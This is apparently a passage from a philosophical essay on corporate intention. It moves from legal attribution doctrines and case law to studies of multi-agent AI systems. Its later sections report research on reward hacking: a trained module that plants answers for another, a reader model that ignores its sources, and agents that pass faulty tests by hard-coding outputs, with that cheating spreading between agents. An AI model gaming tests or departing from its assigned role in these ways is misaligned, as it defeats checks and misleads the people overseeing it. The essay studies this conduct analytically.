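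A shadow director is responsible to the company and sometimes to its creditors. This does not settle French's question, because it does not make that person's intention the company's. If the retired founder is a shadow director, a court can hold him to some of a director's duties, but it still needs a rule of attribution to decide whether the company shared his aims.

The Privy Council's judgment in *Ciban Management Corporation v Citco (BVI) Ltd and another* (2020) deals more directly with how hidden control can commit a company. According to XXIV's *Private Client Update* (2025), the owner of the company, Spectacular, was not its registered shareholder and controlled it "from the shadows through an agent". Spectacular's official director took instructions from the agent and, on the agent's word, granted a power of attorney that the owner had not approved. The owner's side argued that the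 director should have checked. The Privy Council disagreed, because the owner had let the agent pass on instructions in this way and had given the director every reason to rely on the agent.

The judges drew on an older rule, the Duomatic principle. Mendelsohn, of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, explains that if all the shareholders who could vote at a general meeting informally agree on something, their agreement binds the company as a resolution would. The informal agreement can replace the written procedure only because it comes from the people whose votes the procedure requires, so an agreement among employees would not have the same effect.

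### An employee who ignores the policy

American federal law makes companies liable for the crimes of even junior employees. This is vicarious liability, in which one party is liable for another's wrong. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal discounts given by its employees, under a statute that did not require proof that the directors had approved. Courts now generally ask whether the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company.

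*United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972) shows how far the rule extends. Hotels in Portland, Oregon had formed an association to attract conventions and agreed to favor suppliers who contributed money to it. The purchasing agent at the Hilton threatened to take the hotel's business away from a supplier who had not paid. This violated company policy, and his superiors had told him not to take part in the boycott. He admitted acting out of anger and personal pique. The appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction, reasoning that a company could otherwise profit from its employees' crimes and avoid liability by issuing instructions it had little wish to enforce.

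French's policy rule gives the opposite result, because the threat broke an established policy and so was not Hilton's intentional act. The court's rule prevents a company from disowning a crime by adding a sentence to its manual, but it also holds a company liable when the policy was sincere. A purchasing agent losing his temper with a salesman is very weak evidence of what a hotel chain intends.

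Under the Justice Department's guidelines, American prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company should consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether management was involved, and how well the company's compliance program worked. Both policy and practice therefore matter in American law, but practice matters mostly when prosecutors decide on charges and judges set fines. The Volkswagen emissions case ended in a guilty plea under this system, which is partly why it did not settle what the company's management board had known.

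British law confines vicarious liability mostly to offences that need no guilty mind, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Parliament has instead created offences of failing to prevent certain crimes, including bribery and, for large organizations since September 2025, fraud. A company can commit these offences without intending the crime or knowing about it, so a conviction doesn't imply that it did either. Its defence is that it had adequate or reasonable procedures for preventing the crime.

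### Corporate culture in Australia

Section 12.3 of the Australian Criminal Code allows a court to find a company's intention in its culture. If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the court must attribute that state of mind to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offence. The prosecution can prove the authorization or permission in several ways:

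- The board committed the offence intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, or authorized or permitted it.
- A high managerial agent did so. This is someone with duties so responsible that one may fairly take their conduct to represent the company's policy. The company has a defence here if it used due diligence to prevent the conduct.
- A corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach.
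- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

The Code defines culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company as a whole or in the part where the offence took place. This definition covers the enacted structure and also mere attitudes, as some philosophical accounts of culture do. The reference to a part of the company could matter a great deal where engineers in one department have habits that would shock the rest of the company.

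A court that examines a corporation's culture may consider whether the offender reasonably expected that a high managerial agent would have permitted the offence. This expectation is good evidence of whether the corporation meant its written rules to be followed. If a bank clerk alters a customer's form because her manager has praised others for doing so, the bank probably did not mean its written ban on altering forms to be followed. The bank did mean it if she alters the form out of laziness and expects to lose her job if anyone finds out.

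The other parts of the provision fit intention less well. A company's culture may lead to a crime that its managers never wanted. A company that fails to build a law-abiding culture may just be badly run, yet the Code lets a court treat it as having intended the offence. A parent who fails to teach a child not to steal has not intended a theft. One could perhaps defend the provision as a way to punish serious carelessness, but calling that carelessness intention is misleading.

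Prosecutors have made little use of the culture provisions, so few judgments show how they work. Culture is hard to prove, and investigators may find it easier to look for one guilty manager. Australian courts have learned more from a consumer protection case about using a company's practices as evidence of its state of mind.

### Systems intentionality and the online college

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, defends systems intentionality, the theory that a company's systems of conduct, policies and practices manifest its state of mind, meaning that they both reveal and constitute it. Bant means the systems a company actually follows day to day, so a safeguard that exists only in a manual should not count for much. Under this theory, a court interprets the systems objectively and doesn't have to find an individual who had the guilty state of mind.

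This resembles the interpretivist view that a company has whatever intentions best explain its conduct. But an interpretivist may use the system only as evidence, whereas Bant thinks the system also embodies the company's state of mind. Bant applies the idea to groups of companies too. If several subsidiaries work together in one system, that system may show what the parent company knows and intends, even though each subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own chart.

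The theory had its greatest success in court when the High Court of Australia decided *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas. For much of the period in question, these cost between $13,000 and $20,000. The government paid the fees, and each student owed the government that amount plus a 20% loan fee. Students incurred the debt in stages, on "census dates", and could withdraw before each one without paying for that part of the course.

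The college recruited students through agents who earned commission only if a student stayed past a census date. Managers knew that agents might mislead people or sign up those who could not do the course. The college therefore had two safeguards. It telephoned applicants, generally 48 hours after they applied, to check that they understood the debt and could manage the course. It also withdrew students who never went online and could not be reached before the first census date.

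Enrollments began to fall in April 2015, and the agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult". On September 7 the college removed both safeguards, and it then claimed fees for people who had enrolled without them. The trial judge found that this was unconscionable conduct, which consumer law prohibits, and the High Court dismissed the appeals.

The college argued unsuccessfully that its conduct could be unconscionable only if it intended the known risks to come about. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that removing the safeguards was unconscionable even without evidence that the people who decided on it wanted students to suffer. Two of the seven judges, Gordon J and Edelman J, went further and concluded that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. According to Bant, Gordon J reasoned that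 companies "'think' and act through systems", and Edelman J described a "systems liability" that needs no evidence about responsible individuals.

Bant calls this a quiet revolution, but accepts that the endorsement was partial and limited to the issues in the case. Two other judges arguably agreed with what Gordon J said. Bant devised the theory and so has an interest in its success, but the quotations support the claim that two members of the country's highest court adopted something very like it.

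The case is an easy test of the theory, because the college's managers chose the new system themselves. The trial judge found that key staff knew the risks and that sales objectives drove the changes, so a court could have found knowledge and a purpose in the ordinary way. The official process and the actual one also matched after September 7. A better test would be a college whose manual still required the checking call but whose staff had gradually stopped making it without being told to. On Bant's theory, that college might have intended to enroll people without the check, even though nobody had decided to.

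The dispute over when Blake Wills became liable does separate holding a post from exercising its power. Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company and became the college's acting chief executive only on November 20, 2015. The intermediate appeal court held him liable as a knowing participant from that date. In the High Court, Gageler CJ and Jagot J restored the trial judge's earlier date of September 7, when the college removed the safeguards, which made him responsible for what he had helped to do before he held the post. He had chaired the monthly meetings of the college's advisory board and had been involved in the college's management when it adopted the changes.

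### One purchase under several rules

At the solvent company discussed earlier, the plant engineer knew that no laboratory had tested the valves, and the committee signed his form without reading it. The table shows the likely result under each of these rules if knowingly installing untested valves were a crime.

| Rule | What it relies on | Does the engineer's knowledge make the company guilty? |
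|---|---|---|
| Tesco | The constitution, the board and its delegations | Probably not, unless the board gave him full discretion |
| Meridian | The purpose of the statute | Probably, if Parliament wanted the person buying the valves to take care |
| Senior manager test | A person's role in running the business | Only if he helps to run a substantial part of it |
| American vicarious liability | The scope of his job and whom he meant to benefit | Yes, because he was doing his job and wanted the plant to restart on time |
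| Section 12.3 | Culture, or the conduct of senior people | Perhaps, if the habit of signing unread forms led to the crime |
| Systems intentionality | The company's everyday way of working | Unclear, because the system allowed untested valves but had never produced any before |

These rules may still have something to do with real intentions, even though they disagree. If a senior manager deliberately poisoned a river on June 28, 2026 and did it again on June 30, section 250 would make the company guilty of the second crime but not the first, even though nothing inside the company had changed. There could still be a fact about what the company intended, because the older test may simply have been worse. Legislatures also change the rules on human intention, and nobody supposes that people's minds change on the day the new law comes into force.

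Lawmakers give practical reasons for their rules, and these reasons are more revealing than the disagreement. Lord Hoffmann's method in *Meridian* is to work out what will make a statute effective, and under *Bilta* the answer can depend on who is suing whom. A company's actual state of mind could not depend on that, so these decisions are best understood as rules about when a claimant may rely on a director's or employee's state of mind. They leave open what the company itself intended. American vicarious liability also has a practical purpose. It is meant to make the company that profits from its employees' work pay for the crimes they commit in doing it.

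Other rules seem to reflect real differences between companies. If a company's culture directed its staff to break the law, or its board knowingly handed control to someone who did, the company itself plausibly meant to do wrong. Legislatures can create offences that require no intention, as Parliament did with failure to prevent bribery. They still require intention for other crimes, which suggests they think it matters whether a company meant the harm, perhaps because a conviction for fraud carries a stigma that one for poor procedures does not.

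A verdict is weak evidence of what a company intended unless one knows which rule the court applied. The findings of fact behind the verdict are often much better evidence. The Australian courts established who took part in removing the college's safeguards, what they knew about the risks and what they were trying to achieve. Those findings are useful even to someone who rejects systems intentionality or thinks that only human beings have intentions.

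## Whether multi-agent AI systems keep to their assigned roles and routes

In later versions of Peter French's theory, a decision structure can include the behavior of machines as well as people. Software developers now build structures in which machines fill nearly all the positions. In a multi-agent system, several AI agents, usually built on language models, work together on a task in assigned roles. One agent might plan the work, another look up facts and a third check the result. Such a system has something like an organizational chart, and researchers have begun to test whether its agents keep to it.

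### Role prompts and routing code

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools. Designers can use both prompts and code to organize agents, but the two differ in how firmly they constrain what agents do.

Designers usually assign roles with prompts. A role prompt is text that the model receives along with its task, such as an instruction to check other agents' answers and leave the planning to them. It works much like a job description. It makes some outputs more likely, but the model can still produce others.

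Routing rules determine which agent receives each message or subtask, and in what order. If designers write these rules in code, an agent cannot skip a step the way a busy manager might skip a meeting. But the harness delivers the planner's message to the checker whatever it contains, so the routing does not control what the message does. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) point out in *ATC* that an agent can send a message that violates its role through an otherwise valid workflow. Similarly, the solvent company's accounts department made sure that every order carried the committee's signature, but the engineer chose the valves.

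### The module that plants the answer

In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained two small systems and then examined what each part, or module, was doing. They use "role drift" to mean a module's departure from its assigned role while the system keeps working or even works better.

One of the systems answers questions that take several steps. A Decomposer receives the question, along with passages that contain the relevant facts, and splits it into simpler questions. A Solver answers these in order and returns the final answer. The Decomposer's role prompt gives the example "What is the population of the country where Mount Everest is located?" The Decomposer should first ask which country Mount Everest is in, and then ask for the population of "#1", which stands for the Solver's answer. The prompt bans asking for the population of Nepal, because the Decomposer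 would then have answered the first question itself.

Dividing the work this way is useful because a strong model can plan while cheaper ones carry out the steps, several at once, and a person can check each step afterwards. Cao and colleagues gave the Decomposer a model with 7 billion parameters and the Solver one with only 0.5 billion. They chose such a weak Solver partly to put more pressure on the Decomposer to take over.

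The system was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and adjusts the model to make them more likely. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Over ten rounds of training, accuracy on 200 test questions rose from about 24% to 55%, while the share of sub-questions that contained an answer the Solver was supposed to find rose from 14% to 60%. That share tripled in a single round after the fourth, and all three training runs showed a large increase.

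One test question asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The Decomposer correctly starts by asking where Imperial, Texas is. Its next question should refer to that answer as "#1", but it asks which counties are near Pecos County, a name it found in the passages. The Solver still has to find the neighboring county, Crockett, so a planted answer may settle only part of the question.

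This happened because the reward was the same whether the Solver worked out an answer or copied it. The Solver often failed at abstract sub-questions but could copy an answer already in front of it, so planting answers raised the reward at once.

Many of the decisions assigned to the Solver had moved to the Decomposer, although the route had not changed. The Decomposer still wrote a numbered list, the harness passed it to the Solver, and the Solver gave the final answer. The Solver had become rather like the committee that signs the engineer's forms. A designer who looked only at the routing and the accuracy would have thought the system was working as planned and getting better.

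### The Reader that stops reading

The other system answers yes-or-no questions from a collection of Wikipedia passages. One module turns the question into a search query, a fixed search program fetches a passage, and a Reader answers. The Reader's role is to rely on the passage, although its underlying model also retains much general knowledge from earlier training.

The passage and the Reader's memory often agree, so a correct answer does not show which one the Reader used. Cao and colleagues changed the passages to tell the two apart. For example, one question is whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. They replaced the passage that places Mount Diablo in California with one that places it in Nevada, so a Reader that kept to its role would use the passage and answer no.

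The Reader followed the altered passages 86% of the time before reinforcement learning and between 54% and 59% of the time afterwards (the paper reports both figures). A Reader that ignored the passages would have scored about 51%. When the passage was about something else, the trained Reader's role was to say that the passage did not help, but it still answered 19% of questions correctly.

The search program sometimes fetched the wrong passage, so answering from memory was safer. Because training reinforced whatever produced right answers, the Reader gradually came to rely on memory. This is harder to spot than the planted answers, because anyone who reads the Decomposer's messages can find "Pecos County" in them, but a "yes" from memory looks the same as a "yes" from the passage. The Reader would stay accurate until somebody updated the collection, when it would most need the passages.

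### The cost of keeping modules in their roles

Cao and colleagues propose a remedy called Role Anchor. It penalizes a module during training if the role prompt no longer makes the difference that it made before. To measure this difference, they run the same model with the role prompt and with a neutral prompt that leaves out the special instructions. If *h* is the text so far and *v* is a possible next token, the effect of the role prompt on *v* is:

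u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to *v*. Suppose "#1" has a probability of 0.6 with the role prompt and 0.2 with the neutral one. Then u is log 3, or about 1.1, so the role prompt makes the module more likely to write "#1". A negative value would mean the prompt makes it less likely.

At each position in the text, the program calculates the penalty as follows:

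1. It computes u for the five tokens that the model currently considers most likely.
2. It subtracts their average, because adding the same amount to every token's score would not change the module's preferences among them.
3. It does the same for a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.
4. It averages the squared differences between the two sets of values.

Training then maximizes the reward minus λ times the average penalty, where λ sets the strength of the anchor. The module's predictions can still change as it gets better at its task. The penalty applies only if the role prompt starts to affect those predictions differently.

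The method assumes that the role prompt worked reasonably well before training. At that point, the Decomposer planted answers in 21% of its sub-questions with the neutral prompt and in 13% with the role prompt, which explicitly banned doing so. The ban therefore prevented fewer than half of the cases.

These are the average results of three runs by Cao and colleagues near the end of training:

| System | Measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
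|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer and Solver | Correct final answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer and Solver | Sub-questions with a planted answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Reader | Correct final answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader | Answers that followed an altered passage | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader | Correct answers with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |

Role Anchor kept both modules close to their roles, but it lowered accuracy by fewer than 7 percentage points for the Reader and by 25 for the Decomposer and Solver. Cao and colleagues report that the Decomposer and Solver lost 86% of their gain from training, give or take 19 points, averaged over the three runs. They conclude that most of the apparent improvement came from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

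That is probably right, though the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning. To check, Cao and colleagues compared the changes each training round made to the model's weights. Without the anchor, the Decomposer's changes pointed in a fairly consistent direction while the planting spread. With the anchor, they no longer pointed in that direction, but they had almost no other consistent direction either. This could mean that such a weak Solver left little else to learn, or that a strong penalty made learning difficult.

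Keeping a module to its role does not always reduce accuracy. In a separate comparison of anchor strengths, a very light anchor raised the Reader's accuracy from 34% to 41% and made it follow the passages more often. Answering from memory was evidently less reliable than it had seemed in training.

The experiments show that role drift can happen while a system's results improve, but not how common this is. The models were small by current standards, and Cao and colleagues chose tasks where they expected a shortcut. Many developers also build systems from finished models that they never train together, so this particular pressure is absent.

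### How often agents leave their roles

The largest count of failures in multi-agent AI systems suggests that agents seldom disobey their roles. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of systems built on models from 2024 and 2025. Disobeyed roles accounted for only 1.5% of the failures. In ChatDev, for example, where agents play the staff of a software company, one agent ended a discussion without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive.

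The low figure is some evidence that role violations were not a major cause of breakdowns. But a list of failures is a poor way to find role drift as Cao and colleagues define it, because their Decomposer left its role and the system got more answers right. Some departures from assigned roles may also appear under other headings, such as ignoring another agent's input.

Maliha and colleagues looked at individual messages instead. In a pilot study, they labeled turns in recorded conversations as stable or drifted and scored each turn on four things:

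- how far the message was from the agent's own role
- how far it strayed into the roles of others
- whether the agent was permitted to make that kind of statement
- whether it broke an explicit rule about the role

The combined score averaged 0.36 for stable turns and 1.47 for drifted ones. Agents that moved away from their own role also tended to move toward another agent's (correlation 0.76).

The pilot is weak evidence about how agents behave. Maliha and colleagues do not report how many turns they labeled, and the difference in scores mainly shows that the score agrees with the labels. The correlation may partly reflect how they defined the measures, because in a team with ten roles, a message that does not fit one role is quite likely to fit another.

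Their main experiments are more informative. Teams of ten or twelve agents worked through simulated business tasks in which only some agents had permission to approve things or change records. An automated judge decided whether each turn was consistent with the agent's role. These are the results Maliha and colleagues report for the business tasks:

| Team | Role prompts only | Fixed order of communication | Checking and rewriting each message |
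|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one model | 72.6% | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| Ten agents, five families of models | 69.7% | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| Twelve agents, at least five families | 67.4% | 78.2% | 93.5% |

With role prompts alone, the judge found more than a quarter of turns out of role. This is consistent with the 1.5% figure, which is a share of failures, not turns. A fixed order of communication reduced the share of out-of-role turns to roughly a fifth. In one example, an agent that was only supposed to carry out approved actions announced that it would mark a request as approved. The agent was correctly given a turn to speak, but the power to approve requests belonged to others.

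The last column shows the effect of ATC, the system that Maliha and colleagues built to check each message before other agents see it and rewrite it if necessary. In the largest team, ATC also raised the share of tasks completed from 59.2% with prompts alone to 76.4%. Unlike in the Decomposer's case, agents kept to their roles better and also completed more tasks. This makes sense for tasks that depend on getting the right approval. However, the automated judge may have its own biases, and the designers built ATC to produce messages that such a judge would accept.

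An agent can also cause problems by performing its role too strictly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification agent that repeatedly rejected answers that already met the requirements and sent the searching agents back to revise them, which can turn a successful run into a failure. This agent might well score high on role consistency.

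Two other papers on drift contain less evidence about roles than one might expect. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated 847 workflows and reports that task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures are therefore projections from assumptions about how agents behave, not observations of agents at work.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that safety instructions can lose their force as agents summarize them and delegate work to each other. They measured leaks of private information in 4,979 recorded runs. The leakage rate was 27.2% for final outputs and 68.8% for messages between agents. A simulated filter on the final outputs reduced their leakage rate to 2.9% but did not change the rate for messages between agents. These results are a good reason not to judge a system's internal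 workings by its final output, though they do not measure role drift.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Decomposer learned its habit from a reward, but agents can also pick up practices from one another, as new factory workers learn what their colleagues consider a fair day's output. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

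Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for instance by writing code to return the wrong answer that the test required.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

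Some agents cheated before they had seen anyone else do it. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not given the sentence. The official rules therefore conflicted, like those of a company that requires safety tests but cuts the bonus of anyone who waits for the results.

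An accepted cheat may lead other agents to cheat because it seems to be permitted or because it shows them how to pass. Vaid found that copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so apparent permission mattered. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in another of Vaid's experiments an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

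Cheating also spread without official approval. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors and none of the code had a label. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid calls this a group norm, meaning that agents do what they see others do and what the group appears to tolerate. That is weaker than a rule in the enacted structure, which members must treat as binding. The men in the bank wiring room hit colleagues who worked too fast, but no agent in Vaid's experiments punished another for being honest. The only criticism came from honest agents and was aimed at cheating. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label. After an accepted cheat, 82% still cheated despite a warning. Vaid had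 a model write these warnings from a fixed prompt, so they were not spontaneous.

The practice was not very durable either, and it seems to have been tied to particular conversations rather than to the job. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

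The agents' behavior also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The setup was also unusual, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are still strong evidence that the same agents, under the same written ban, may behave very differently once they see what other agents have done.

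### What the answer-planting system intended

If the system as a whole intends anything when the Decomposer writes "Pecos County" into a sub-question, it presumably intends to answer the question. It is less clear whether the system also intends the Decomposer to do the Solver's work.

On the chart view, the role prompts and the routing code are the decision structure. The list went to the Solver as it should, and the Solver's final answer counts as the system's. Answering correctly fits the system's general policy, so by French's test the system intentionally answered the question. But the role prompt banned planting answers, so the planting was not an intentional act of the system. A developer could then disown an act by putting a sentence in a prompt, as easily as a company can by putting one in a manual.

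French could again reply that a ban is not an established policy if the Decomposer breaks it in most of its sub-questions, but nobody can learn that from the prompts. The chart is also misleading about how the system reaches its answers. Anyone who relied on it would think the Solver had worked out which county Imperial is in.

The answer is less definite for the enacted structure. Planting answers was certainly a regular practice by the end of training. But the Solver had no way to object if the Decomposer planted an answer, and no reason to object if it did not. If the modules are the only members, the practice looks more like a common habit, such as office workers drinking coffee at eleven, than a rule.

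Training rewarded right answers, however the modules produced them, and would have favored honest decomposition just as much if the Solver had been able to handle it. The training process might still count as part of the organization, since it corrected the Decomposer much as pay and promotion correct employees. But even then it is hard to treat the reward as enforcing a rule in favor of planting, and nothing enforced any rule after training ended.

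The developers, more plausibly than the modules, treat a rule as binding. In Michael Bratman's terms, they might be the kernel, the people who share the policy behind a rule, while the modules at most conform to it. On this reading, the rule against planting answers was still in force and the Decomposer broke it, because Cao and colleagues objected when they found out. If other developers discovered the same thing and kept the system because it scores well, they would have accepted the practice. One could then say that the organization made up of the developers and their system intends the Decomposer to plant answers, though the intention would come mainly from the developers.

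The conduct view does not require anyone to accept a rule. An interpretivist asks which goals best explain what the system does, including what it would do if it met an obstacle. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) similarly ties goal-directedness to how an agent would have changed its actions to reach its goal in other circumstances.

Cao and colleagues ran almost exactly the right test on the Reader. The answer in a passage is usually the same as the answer in the Reader's memory, but in the altered passages the two differed. The trained Reader often still gave the answer from memory. Its behavior therefore does not support the claim that the system aims to report what its documents contain, even though the designers built it to do that.

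The evidence about the Decomposer is less complete. One test would be to replace the weak Solver with a strong one and see whether the Decomposer stops planting answers. If it planted them only where the Solver would probably fail, planting would look like a means the system uses to get answers right. If it kept planting them where this was pointless or harmful, a habit left over from training would be a better explanation. Cao and colleagues did not run this test, though they suspect the shortcut might not work with other modules.

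The system showed persistence and adjustment *during* training, when the planting spread quickly as soon as it began to earn reward. But an interpretivist has to decide whose conduct this was. The training program, which changed the Decomposer's weights, is not part of the system that answers questions afterwards. A person who learned a trick to earn a reward might remember why she learned it, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the Decomposer keeps such a reason.

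The conduct view therefore gives the most useful answer, though a modest one. The system behaves as if it aimed at the kind of right answers that earned rewards in training. There is no good evidence that it intended to bypass the Solver. The designers did not want the bypass and the reward did not require it, so it is much like the outcomes in human organizations that nobody chose.

### How far the comparison with firms holds

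Multi-agent systems seem much easier to study than firms. Melville Dalton spent years inside a factory to find out who had influence there, whereas a developer can record all the messages between agents and read them the next day. The researchers who counted emails at large companies could not read them, but Cao and colleagues could check every sub-question for a planted answer.

A developer can also run the same task on a multi-agent system a hundred times with one thing changed, such as a blocked message or a replaced agent. Researchers can't rerun a company's board meeting without the finance director, and research on companies has no close equivalent to Vaid's experiments, which changed a single label on the same piece of code.

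Even complete logs leave some things out. The Reader's messages did not show whether it had used the passage, and an agent's written reasoning may omit what led to its answer. Complete logs are also not always available. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) observes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a shared workspace. In other teams, each agent keeps a private context and may work for a different person or company. An investigator might then have to ask several owners for their records, as in a dispute between firms.

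The agents in a system may also all run on the same model. Private motives like executive X's bribe are then less of a problem, because the agents have no separate careers or bank accounts, though their instructions and information may differ. But their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared practice. If 20 employees independently adopt a custom, something about the workplace probably explains it, whereas 20 copies of a model may do the same thing simply because they share a disposition.

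Vaid's results suggest that the cheating depended on both the model and the team. The same model rarely cheated alone but nearly always did after an accepted cheat, and when Claude Opus 5.5 was in the same position, the cheating did not spread. A company can usually replace its staff over ten years and go on in much the same way, whereas a developer can replace the model behind every agent in an afternoon and get a system that behaves quite differently, even with the same prompts and routing. This makes French's idea that an organization's identity lies in its structure harder to apply to such a system.

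It is also unclear whether any agent accepts a rule as binding. Claude Opus 5.5 followed its instructions when it reported the faulty test, but an agent can follow an instruction without regarding it as a standard for itself and others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. If they lack it, they cannot treat anything as binding in H. L. A. Hart's sense, and only the people who build and run the system could. Researchers could at least look for outward signs of acceptance by testing whether agents criticize, without being prompted, a colleague who breaks a rule.

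Christian List and Philip Pettit require less for agency. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) explains that an agent on their definition has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to process both so as to act when the world fails to match what motivates it. Their example is a simple robot, and *Beyond Personhood* finds it reasonable to argue that a highly capable language model would qualify. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, they also hold that a group can be an agent in its own right without its members sharing beliefs or desires. A multi-agent system could therefore have intentions on this definition even if none of its agents accepts any rule.

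But the definition does not settle whether the agent is the whole system or only one of its parts. List's example of the three judges is convincing because the court reaches a verdict that none of them holds, so the verdict has to belong to the court. A system whose Decomposer keeps to its role is a little like that court, since the Decomposer asks questions without answering them and the Solver answers them without seeing the plan behind them. When the Decomposer gives the Solver the answers, it has already settled much of what the system will say, and the Solver mostly writes it down. This kind of role drift therefore weakens the case for ascribing an intention to the whole system, even though it makes the system better at its task.
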